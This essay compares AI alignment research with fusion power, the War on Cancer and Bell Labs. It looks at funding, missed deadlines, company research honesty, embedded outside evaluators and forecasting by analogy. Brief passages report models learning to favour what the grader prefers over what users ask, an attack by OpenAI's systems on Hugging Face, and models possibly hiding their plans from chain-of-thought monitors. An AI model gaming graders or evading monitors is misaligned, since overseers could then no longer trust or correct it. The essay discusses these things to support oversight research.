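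In *Fusion power's future*, the plasma physicist Peter Turchi (2022) gives a more exact version of the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away. He recalls that when the programmes were 10 years old, the reactor was 10 years away, and that when they were 20 years old, it was 20 years away. The Pareto model of research difficulty predicts this pattern if α is 1 and work proceeds at a steady rate, because there is then always an even chance that the search will last at least as long again as it already has. In 1980 the rule would have given even odds of success by 2009, a forecast only a little less optimistic than Congress's.

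Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022 about when fusion would arrive, and concluded that the joke about fusion always being decades away is out of date. On their straight-line fit, the expected wait shrank by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and by 4.3 years per decade for a commercial plant. But the wait would shrink by ten years per decade if the forecast dates held steady, so the dates were slipping by 7.5 and 5.7 years per decade. Neither trend was statistically significant, and many of the statements just repeated the joke. A curve fit the data better than a straight line and showed growing optimism since about 2010, which may reflect progress or may only reflect the arrival of companies with a commercial interest in optimistic forecasts.

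### A timetable for each budget

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five levels of funding, which it called Logics, and gave a separate timetable for each.

| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I: basic research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
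| II: moderate growth, one project after another | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV: accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The planners expected a faster programme to save money, up to a point, because it would have fewer years of running costs. They expected only the crash programme to cost much more. They also warned that going faster could raise the risk of failure, since engineers would have to design each machine before they had learned everything from the last one.

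Congress never provided the funding that the 1998 date required. Based on Rowberg's figures, adjusted for inflation, the fusion budget was about $322 million in 1982, when level III required $755 million and even level II required $403 million. By 1990 the budget had fallen to about $173 million, less than a third of what level II required that year. From 1978 to 1998 the programme received about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, or 29% of the cost of level III.

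Oil prices explain much of this. Funding surged during the energy crises of the 1970s and fell away when oil became cheap again. In a new plan, the Department of Energy (1985) said that the country still wanted fusion but that there was "less urgency", and dropped the goal of a working reactor by 2000.

### Tokamaks and ITER

The money also went to fewer designs. In the early 1960s Congress twice told officials to choose among the five approaches they were funding, and the officials refused because it was too early to tell which was best. Then Soviet physicists got much better results from the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine in which a strong current through the plasma helps confine it.

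The 1976 planners favoured the tokamak but kept other designs going. They planned to rate the physics and engineering of each design as good, fair or poor, starting with tokamaks in 1979, followed by a rival called the magnetic mirror in 1982 and the rest in 1985. A poor result for tokamaks could have moved the main effort to another design. But when funding levelled off in the early 1980s, the department shut down a large mirror machine and concentrated on tokamaks, partly because the programme could no longer afford both a leading design and a backup.

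From the late 1980s the largest national programmes planned their next big step together: ITER, a tokamak now under construction in France. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a Q of 10. It will not supply electricity. *Fusion breeding and pure fusion development perceptions and misperceptions* (2022) calculates that a power station could turn 500 megawatts of heat into about 170 megawatts of electricity, of which the heating systems would use about 150.

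ITER's members signed the treaty in 2006. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the date for first plasma moved from 2016 to 2019, then to 2020 and 2025. In 2024 managers dropped that milestone and said research would start in 2034. ITER (2024) points out that the 2025 test would have been brief and of little scientific value, so the nine years between the two dates overstate the delay. The machine is now due to reach full magnetic energy in 2036 instead of 2033, and to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039 instead of 2035.

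Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, lists the causes as late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, the Covid pandemic and "unrealistic plans". Assembly has recently gone better. Workers installed the sixth of the reactor chamber's nine sections in July 2026, almost six months early according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh in late November, and the last two should follow by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The cost is still rising. Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power* (2026) reports that the European Union's auditors now put Europe's share alone at €25.8 billion.

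Waiting for one enormous machine, ITER, has also slowed fusion's progress. The fusion power that tokamaks could produce grew nearly a trillionfold in about 30 years, and in 1997 the European machine JET reached a Q of about 0.6. No magnetic machine has beaten that gain since. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, say one could call ITER the main obstacle to newer approaches, because it ties up so much money and talent, or credit it with keeping the field alive and training its workforce. They prefer the first view, which is unsurprising because they promote rival approaches, but 29 years is a long time for a field to wait for its next big experiment.

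### The 2022 ignition result and private companies

Laser fusion passed break-even in December 2022, when researchers at the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a capsule of fuel and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. They had originally aimed to do this by 2012.

The experiment proved that controlled ignition is possible, but it did not come close to what a power station would need. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, and a generator would have turned the 3.15 megajoules released by fusion into only about 1 megajoule of electricity. A power station would also have to fire more than once a second, and Rafelski and Steinmetz note that no existing laser powerful enough for ignition can fire that often. The government built the facility mainly to study nuclear weapons, so its designers had little reason to make it efficient.

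Any reactor that burns tritium has to make its own, because hardly any exists in nature. Rafelski and Steinmetz estimate that a one-gigawatt power station would need about 160 kilograms a year, while the laboratories they list hold less than 100 grams each. They think making the tritium and capturing the neutrons' energy is harder than starting the reaction. A researcher who had forecast only the date of ignition would have missed this problem.

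Private companies have brought back some of the diversity of designs that governments gave up. They are building compact tokamaks with stronger magnets, twisted machines called stellarators, and other designs. They raised more than $9 billion between 2020 and October 2025, according to Energy Jobline's *Is fusion finally within reach?* (2025). As of September 2026, none of the magnetic machines had reached break-even, and companies have missed dates too. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (Manheimer, 2024) lists examples. Helion predicted scientific break-even by 2017, TAE promised a commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020, and in 2014 Lockheed promised a prototype in five years.

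Manheimer expects all the companies to fail, but these missed dates don't show that they will. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026) disputes publicity suggesting that commercial fusion could arrive within 10 to 20 years. Governments are also careful about dates now. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission announced that it wants rules and finance for commercial fusion plants in place by 2034, but it set no date for producing electricity.

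### Whether money would have been enough

Supporters of fusion reply that the old forecasts depended on money that never came. This is a fair defence of the 1976 plan, which gave a cost for each date. The government provided less than a third of the money needed for a reactor by 1998, and nobody can know whether the reactor would have worked with full funding. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) goes much further, suggesting that $30 billion a year since 1980 would probably have started a fusion revolution by about 2000. Each year's spending would have been nearly the total cost of level III, even after adjusting that cost for inflation up to 2000, and far more than the 1976 planners thought they could usefully spend.

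The defence works less well for other dates. In 1971 officials said that with adequate funding they could show by 1980 that fusion was feasible. Congress increased the budget almost sixfold after inflation between 1973 and 1977, but researchers did not reach break-even by 1980. The large American tokamak built with this money eventually reached a Q of only about 0.3. The National Ignition Facility also got its lasers, but it was ten years late.

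The American budget was also only part of world spending on fusion. In 1976 the United States did about a third of the world's fusion research, and by 2000 Europe and Japan each had considerably larger programmes, though they hadn't built a fusion power station either.

Delay also made funding harder to get. Rowberg thinks Congress turned the programme towards basic science partly because practical fusion seemed much further off than it had in the 1970s. More money would very probably have produced larger machines sooner, and might have kept work on the mirror design going. It would not have guaranteed meeting the 1998 target, because the planners also assumed that each machine would work well enough to justify the next.

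### The promise to conquer cancer

The American campaign against cancer is a good test of the funding explanation because it was funded. In December 1969, campaigners led by the philanthropist Mary Lasker took out newspaper advertisements telling Nixon that he could cure cancer. The campaigners quoted the cancer specialist Sidney Farber, who believed that a cure was close and that only will, money and planning were missing, and suggested 1976, the country's 200th birthday, as a target.

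Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The law gave the National Cancer Institute more independence and much more money, but set no date for a cure. The institute's budget grew from about $230 million in 1971 to about $1 billion in 1980, roughly doubling after inflation.

Some scientists had objected that this was the wrong time for a moonshot. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared it to trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. He was largely right, because in 1971 nobody knew which genes turn a normal cell into a cancerous one.

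The plan for a single cure failed because cancer is hundreds of diseases. Many combinations of genetic damage can make cells grow uncontrollably, and a drug that corrects one may do nothing for another. By the 1970s doctors could cure many children with leukaemia by combining several drugs, and they hoped to do the same for common adult cancers. Some rarer cancers, such as testicular cancer, became curable, but most advanced tumours of the lung, bowel and breast did not.

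In 1986 the statistician John Bailar and his colleague Elaine Smith published a famous assessment, *Progress Against Cancer?* They found that the age-adjusted death rate from cancer had risen by 8.7% between 1962 and 1982, from 170.2 to 185.1 deaths per 100,000 people. The adjustment accounts for the fact that older people get more cancer, so an ageing population has more deaths even if treatment stays the same. Bailar and Smith concluded that the country was losing the war and should do more research on prevention.

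They had good reason to prefer death rates to survival rates, because earlier diagnosis can raise survival rates without delaying any deaths. Suppose a patient dies at 70 of a tumour that doctors found at 67. If a new scan had found it at 64 and treatment had made no difference, the patient would have counted as a five-year survivor but would still have died at 70.

But death rates also respond slowly. Lung cancer caused much of the rise, and the lung cancer deaths of 1982 reflected decades of earlier smoking. The death rate from all other cancers combined had been falling. Bailar and Smith were right that treatment had not produced the promised victory, but their measure could not yet show the effect of people giving up cigarettes.

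Officials repeatedly set deadlines for progress against cancer. In the mid-1980s the National Cancer Institute aimed to halve the cancer death rate by 2000, but the rate fell by less than a tenth. In 2003 the institute's director set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015.

### What reduced cancer deaths

The US cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by about a third by 2023. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Statistics, 2026* estimates that the decline prevented 4.8 million deaths.

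Prevention and screening contributed more than better treatment. In 2024 Katrina Goddard of the National Cancer Institute and colleagues used models to estimate how many deaths from lung, breast, bowel, cervical and prostate cancer Americans had avoided between 1975 and 2020. They attributed 80% of the 5.94 million deaths avoided to prevention and screening. Less smoking alone accounted for about 3.45 million. Treatment mattered most for breast cancer, where it accounted for about three quarters of the deaths avoided. The study leaves out leukaemias and other cancers for which drugs made a large difference, so the 80% does not apply to cancer as a whole.

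By the 1950s, two decades before the National Cancer Act, researchers had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. The largest gain therefore came from getting people to act on an old finding. Similarly, if AI companies leave known safeguards unused, persuading or requiring them to adopt those safeguards might prevent more harm than another alignment research agenda would.

The funding for basic research produced benefits later, often in areas it wasn't aimed at. The institute spent heavily on a search for viruses that cause human cancer and found few. But in 1976 researchers studying a chicken virus discovered that its cancer-causing gene was a copy of a normal animal gene. This helped to show that cancer comes from damage to a cell's own genes, and eventually led to drugs aimed at specific mutations. One of these drugs, imatinib, was approved in 2001 and lets most patients with one type of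 leukaemia live with the disease for decades.

Methods developed in the search for cancer viruses also helped scientists identify HIV in the 1980s. The first HIV drug, AZT, was a failed cancer treatment from 1964. Both results greatly benefited society, but neither would have helped a funder who needed a cancer cure by 1976. In alignment, by-products could even be harmful, since a better method of controlling a model may also make the model more useful and so speed up the development of powerful AI.

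### Which causes apply to alignment

Missing basic knowledge is the cause that applies most clearly to alignment. Fusion researchers understood the nuclear reaction but not how a hot plasma would behave in a large machine. Cancer researchers did not understand the disease. Alignment researchers lack a tested theory of how training produces a model's goals. A large budget would therefore probably fund a lot of work on methods that turn out not to matter, as the cancer budget did in the search for cancer viruses.

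Slow experiments delayed both fields, fusion more than cancer research. ITER's researchers will have waited 28 years from the treaty to the start of research. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of women with breast cancer received very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by transplants of their own stem cells, before trials showed that this did not help them live longer. Alignment researchers mostly avoid this problem when they study existing models, but they can't avoid it for systems that nobody has built.

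Alignment funders can still avoid the risk of committing early to one design. ITER's members make its parts in their own countries under a treaty, so no single person can change course as Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos. A large alignment institute would find it similarly hard to change course if its funders or partners had promised to support one agenda for decades. As a safeguard, the 1976 planners sensibly set dates in advance for comparing the leading design with its rivals. Funders could do the same, provided they also protect enough money to sustain the rivals until those dates.

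Underfunding held back fusion, but it does not explain why cancer remained uncured in the 1970s. It is also not obviously the main problem in alignment, where funding is growing much faster than staff. It could become a problem if AI share prices fell, as it did for fusion when oil became cheap. Alignment researchers who predict dates could therefore give a date for each level of funding and state the results they are assuming, as the 1976 fusion planners did.

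Fusion energy and the War on Cancer cannot show how often large research missions meet their target dates, because people remember these two partly for being late, just as they remember Apollo for succeeding. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how many such missions finished on time.

### Partial success before a deadline

A fusion power station would still be valuable in 2060, and a cancer drug that arrived 30 years late would still save lives. Alignment researchers may not have the option of finishing late, so the value of their work depends on what they have ready by the deadline.

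Partial progress was worth more in the War on Cancer than in fusion energy. Preventing a third of cancer deaths is worth roughly a third as much as preventing all of them, but a reactor with a Q of 0.6 supplies no electricity and is useful only as a step towards a better one. Some alignment work resembles cancer research in this respect. Monitoring that catches half of all attempts at sabotage would prevent some disasters, and a reliable test for hidden goals could persuade a company or a government to delay a dangerous system. A mathematical theory of safe agents that is half finished at the deadline would probably be as little use as the reactor. If time is short, this is a reason to favour agendas that produce something usable along the way, even if a slower one would eventually solve more of the problem.

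## Bell Labs and other company laboratories

Governments ran the main fusion and cancer programmes, but many alignment researchers work for companies, and some of them study products their employer sells. The most famous company laboratory was Bell Labs, owned by the American telephone company AT&T. Its researchers had a real telephone network to learn from and still made basic discoveries. It therefore looks like a good precedent for alignment work inside AI companies, except that AT&T had a monopoly, while AI companies compete hard with each other.

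### How a telephone monopoly paid for research

AT&T and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, set up Bell Labs in 1925. AT&T's local telephone companies paid for the laboratory's basic research through a fee based on their revenue, and regulators let them pass the cost on to customers. Those customers had no other telephone company to switch to, so the laboratory had a steady income for decades and lost little by publishing.

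Most of the staff at Bell Labs developed equipment. A minority did research and had a lot of freedom within fields that mattered to the telephone system. Richard Nelson, who wrote the model of parallel prototypes, studied the transistor project in 1962. He found that managers picked good people and broad subjects, and mostly let scientists choose their own experiments and help with each other's.

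Telephone exchanges relied on slow mechanical switches and on vacuum tubes that burned out, so in 1945 Bell Labs formed a group to study solid materials that might replace them. William Shockley's first design for an amplifier failed. John Bardeen proposed that electrons trapped at the material's surface were stopping it from working, and he and Walter Brattain studied the surface instead of trying more designs. They had a working transistor by December 1947.

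Bell Labs also produced Claude Shannon's theory of information, the first practical silicon solar cell and the Unix operating system. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found radiation left over from the Big Bang while trying to remove noise from an antenna. Work done at Bell Labs has won at least ten Nobel Prizes.

The monopoly also let AT&T hold back inventions it disliked. The historian Mark Clark found that Bell Labs had good magnetic recorders in the 1930s, but AT&T kept them off the market because managers feared that people would use the telephone less if calls could be recorded. An AI company could likewise hold back an alignment method that works but makes its product slower or less popular.

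Bell Labs is well known because it succeeded, so we can't use it to judge what a typical company laboratory achieves. It is more useful as evidence about the conditions that help research succeed. Its scientists worked close to the problem, with funding that didn't depend on quick results. AI companies can clearly put researchers close to the problem, but it is less clear that they can offer such funding.

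### Opening Bell's patents

In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all of its roughly 7,800 existing patents without charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measures how much other inventors then used them by comparing how often later patents cited Bell's patents and a matched group from other companies. The matched patents were from the same year and technical class, and had received as many citations as Bell's before the case began.

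Other companies built on Bell's patents more often after the settlement. An early version of the study put the increase in citations at 17% over the first five years, much of it from young and small companies. But the increase came only outside telecommunications equipment. AT&T's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so an outsider who improved a telephone switch had almost nobody to sell it to.

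Patent citations are an imperfect measure of invention, but the contrast between the two markets suggests that free ideas helped people who could use them. AI companies publish many of their safety methods. Outsiders can test these methods on openly released models, but they usually cannot retrain the most capable models or change how a company monitors them. Publication alone may therefore lead to little outside work on the systems that matter most.

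### Why companies cut back on science

Most large American companies later moved away from the Bell Labs approach. *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found that listed companies' scientific publications fell by about 20% per decade between 1980 and 2006. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2020), their follow-up with Jungkyu Suh, reports that research's share of business R&D spending fell from about 30% in 1985 to under 20% in 2015. The rest goes to development, turning known science into products.

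The companies kept patenting, and their patents kept citing science, so they still needed it, but they increasingly got it from universities and start-ups. Arora and colleagues connect the change with foreign competition and with companies selling a narrower range of products, which gives them fewer uses for an unexpected discovery.

Bell Labs shrank too. AT&T lost its local monopolies in 1984 and spun off most of the laboratory in 1996 as part of Lucent, an equipment maker. In 2008 a later owner, Alcatel-Lucent, said it would stop doing basic physics research.

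Competition probably contributed to the general decline. Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer studied about 800,000 company publications from 1980 to 2015 and found that companies did more research when they used it in their own inventions, and less when rivals used it. AI companies are an exception to the trend. Google researchers published the Transformer, and every rival then built on it, which also gives companies a reason to publish less in future.

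Some safety research escapes this problem, because a company benefits if its rivals avoid a disaster. Such research can still lose out to product work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, but dissolved the team less than a year later. Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, now also answers to investors who can compare its results with its rivals' every quarter. A company laboratory is therefore a risky place for unfashionable research that needs twenty years, though perhaps a good one for work that improves next year's model.

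### Whether companies report bad results

The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön joined Bell Labs in 1998 and soon reported transistors made from single molecules and superconductivity in materials where nobody had seen it before. In 2001 he was an author of a new paper about every eight days. Then colleagues and outside physicists noticed that the same graphs, down to the random noise, appeared in papers about different experiments. Bell Labs asked a committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University to investigate. In September 2002 the committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined, and *Science* and *Nature* withdrew 15 papers between them.

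The committee found that Schön had done nearly all the measurements alone and that no co-author or colleague had witnessed the most important results. He had no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his raw data. Colleagues who reviewed his papers before publication therefore judged finished graphs. In *Plastic Fantastic* (2009), Eugenie Samuel Reich argues that their questions helped him, because he learned what they expected to see and produced it.

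Universities have had many frauds too, so one fraud at a company does not show that companies are less honest. Medicine offers a better test, because researchers can compare many studies by who paid for them. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 such comparisons. Studies funded by the maker of a drug or device were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that it worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 60% of other studies reported that a product worked, about 76% of company-funded ones would.

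The company-funded studies did no worse on standard checks of method, such as whether patients were properly randomised. The difference may come from choices that those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. Some of it could also arise without bias, if companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work.

Companies can also leave a bad result unpublished. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared successful, while the FDA considered only 51% positive.

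Turner could calculate this only because the FDA had the full record. Nobody outside an AI company has an equivalent list of all its safety tests, so outsiders can't calculate how selectively it publishes. AI companies do release some unflattering findings. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI showing that, as training by reward progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for. A few such cases are encouraging, but they don't show what share of the bad results is published.

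### What outside evaluators can see and publish

AI companies have started to let outsiders see more of the record. As recently as November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* stated that the company reviewed and approved outside testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that gave them no right to approve the final report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But each company could drop out without an announcement. METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions.

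On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment and desks. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; and Transluce and Goodfire, which examine how models work and behave. The terms differ a good deal.

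| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions of a model from OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | As above, but OpenAI cannot redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |
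| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | As above, and no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September, but the company's arrangements fall short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. One critic said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

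Apollo also has difficulty using what employees tell it. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal.

The first large result came from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

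A British parliamentary committee then asked for the missing parts. Anthropic refused on 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

This access partly fixes what went wrong with Schön, because outsiders now see more than the finished graphs. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Everyone else still has to trust METR, as doctors would have had to trust the FDA if it had kept the antidepressant files to itself. Transluce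 will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is not a public regulator.

### Fast feedback and similar agendas

The best argument for doing alignment research inside AI companies is that some problems appear only there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A researcher inside the company can compare versions of a model from different stages of training, form a theory about what went wrong and test it on the next run. An outsider may wait months for the finished model and never see the earlier versions. If time is short, that difference could matter more than any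 other in this comparison.

The main worry is that researchers at different companies will pursue the same research directions, since they study similar models, move between the same employers and face the same commercial pressure. The most direct evidence is a few years old. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. They identified two more approaches on which none of the three companies had published. They expected companies to keep neglecting three areas: the safety of many AI systems interacting, designs that are safe from the start, and deliberately training misaligned models to study them.

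The last forecast turned out to be wrong, because Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment in 2025 was that kind of study. A count of papers also leaves out research that companies don't publish. The count is some evidence that the companies share gaps, but not that their methods would fail together.

The evidence of convergence is clearer in what the companies promise. METR keeps a list of elements that their safety policies share. But companies with similar rules about when to test a model can still do very different research, and similarity is desirable for some rules, such as those on reporting serious incidents.

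It is more worrying that companies and outside evaluators share a method. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. It warns that this could stop working if training changed how models reason. METR's early 2026 pilot and Transluce's agreement both include models' raw written reasoning as well. If models learned to leave their real plans out of it, company monitors and outside evaluators could miss the same problem. One of Apollo's tasks at OpenAI is to find out whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, which is a sensible use of an outside team.

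Companies can also check each other's work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they tested each other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying, "No single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone." But a competitor with similar methods is a less useful check than a team that starts from different assumptions.

Most of the model access granted in late 2026 is for assessing a company's safety work, and much less is for developing different methods. Philanthropic funders could pay researchers to develop those methods, starting with agendas that companies have little reason to pursue, and try to negotiate model access along with the grant. Without that access, the researchers could end up like the inventors who could use Bell's telephone patents for free but had no access to the telephone network.

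## When comparisons give opposite advice

A funder who relies on a single comparison can find one to justify almost any grant they already wanted to make. They could cite Bell Labs as a reason to hire good people and leave them alone, or the Manhattan Project as a reason to put one person in charge and hurry. Fusion researchers, however, have missed one target date after another. Some of the conflicts between these precedents disappear once we specify what people spread out or concentrated, but the comparisons still disagree about how soon a solution could arrive.

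### The reference class problem

A probability estimated from past cases can depend on which cases we count. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a successful tournament forecaster, discusses how long North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, will live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. We could also look at dictators of small countries. But if we count only dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi died after giving up his nuclear programme, Kim is the only case.

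Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually treat it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main rival accounts of probability face versions of it. For instance, someone who treats a probability as a personal degree of belief still has to decide which statistics should influence that belief.

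*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. Whether alignment as a whole will succeed is a single case. But a large funder makes hundreds of smaller predictions, such as whether a grant will produce a result that another team can repeat within two years. By recording and checking those predictions, it could learn which earlier grants are the best guide to new ones.

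Arguments about which comparison fits AI often become what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls "reference class tennis". Each side picks the class that supports its conclusion, and whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that their class was the right one. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* gives three examples for AI that rapidly improves itself. A blogger compared it with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which had supposedly failed. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design.

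### Hanson and Yudkowsky on past cases

Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued about this since at least 2005. Their starting point was Daniel Kahneman's story about writing a school textbook on decision-making. His team expected to finish in about two years. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. He had not used this knowledge in his own estimate.

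Hanson wants to apply the same method to much less familiar events. For a supposedly unprecedented event, he suggested collecting earlier predictions of supposedly unique events and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that Hanson must have had a good idea of the result when he chose those predictions as the comparison. There was also no ready-made list of such predictions, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the examples that suited them.

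Hanson later estimated that animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolated that in the next phase of growth, the economy would double every one or two weeks.

Yudkowsky objected that the evidence for this kind of forecasting comes from tasks like homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early. They finished one day early, which matched what they said they had done in the past. He argued that a student's next essay is about as similar to the earlier ones as those are to each other, but self-improving AI differs from farming far more than one essay differs from another. For cases that different, he would rather reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions.

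Hanson answered that he had given many other arguments and was not trying to end the discussion. He sees the two methods as ends of a continuum, and thinks people should ask how well the concepts in a forecast have worked before. This is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky, because "intelligence" and "self-improvement" have little track record in forecasting. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson would also like people who expect AI soon to build concrete models based on past cases.

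By Yudkowsky's standard, drug development is not a proper reference class for alignment, because drugs resemble each other much more than any of them resembles an alignment agenda. A mixed class of large research efforts fits the standard better, because the atomic bomb, the genetic code and fusion power differ so much that alignment may not stand out among them. But those efforts took anywhere from six and a half years to more than 75, so a forecast based on them has to span a very wide range.

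Stuart Armstrong's *The Outside View isn't magic* treats forecasting from past cases as ordinary induction. He thinks it is mainly useful for showing that a person is biased or that their model leaves something out. Arguments about which past cases to use end once people can explain the pattern. For example, when a government rewards schools for higher test scores, schools find ways to raise the scores without teaching children more. Someone who understands why this happens can predict when it won't, such as when the people who have a reason to manipulate a measure are unable to.

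Armstrong doubts Hanson's growth forecast because it relies on very few data points and because each transition has its own explanation. One commenter disagreed, suggesting that the last three transitions may all have come from changes in how innovations spread. Armstrong makes an exception for human biases, which can plausibly work the same way in different eras. On this view, the missed dates in fusion and cancer research are a good reason to distrust optimistic dates for alignment, even if the fields have nothing else in common.

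The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term "outside view", the usual name for forecasting from similar cases. He found people using it for trend lines, expert surveys, corrections for bias and even the feeling that an idea sounds too strange. He worried that the shared term gave these methods the good reputation of real base rates, and asked people to name the method they were using. Yudkowsky predicted that people would call everything "reference class forecasting" instead. Kokotajlo thought that would still help, because others could then ask which class they used and why.

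Hanson also applied his method to alignment, in *An Outside View of AI Control*. He looked at how people learned to control machines and organisations, and concluded that most improvements came after people had seen real ones go wrong. People a thousand years ago could have done little useful work on controlling a modern company. He therefore suggested that people worried about AI could save their money for later or improve institutions in general.

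Hanson assumed that AI able to do most jobs was centuries away unless people first learned to copy human brains into computers. He also assumed that there would be no sudden takeoff and that failures would mostly harm the people nearby. If we keep his comparison and change only the date, the advice reverses. AI systems now exist and misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so his comparison suggests that work on control should now start to become useful.

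### Experiments on forecasting by analogy

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether a structured procedure makes analogies more useful. (This is a different Armstrong.) Experts listed past cases that resembled a new one, rated how similar each was, and matched each past outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. An administrator then derived the forecast from their answers, so the experts had less chance to adjust the result.

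The experts forecast decisions in eight conflicts. They were right 32% of the time without the procedure, little better than chance, and 46% of the time with it. Those who used the procedure, thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Working together did not make the experts more accurate.

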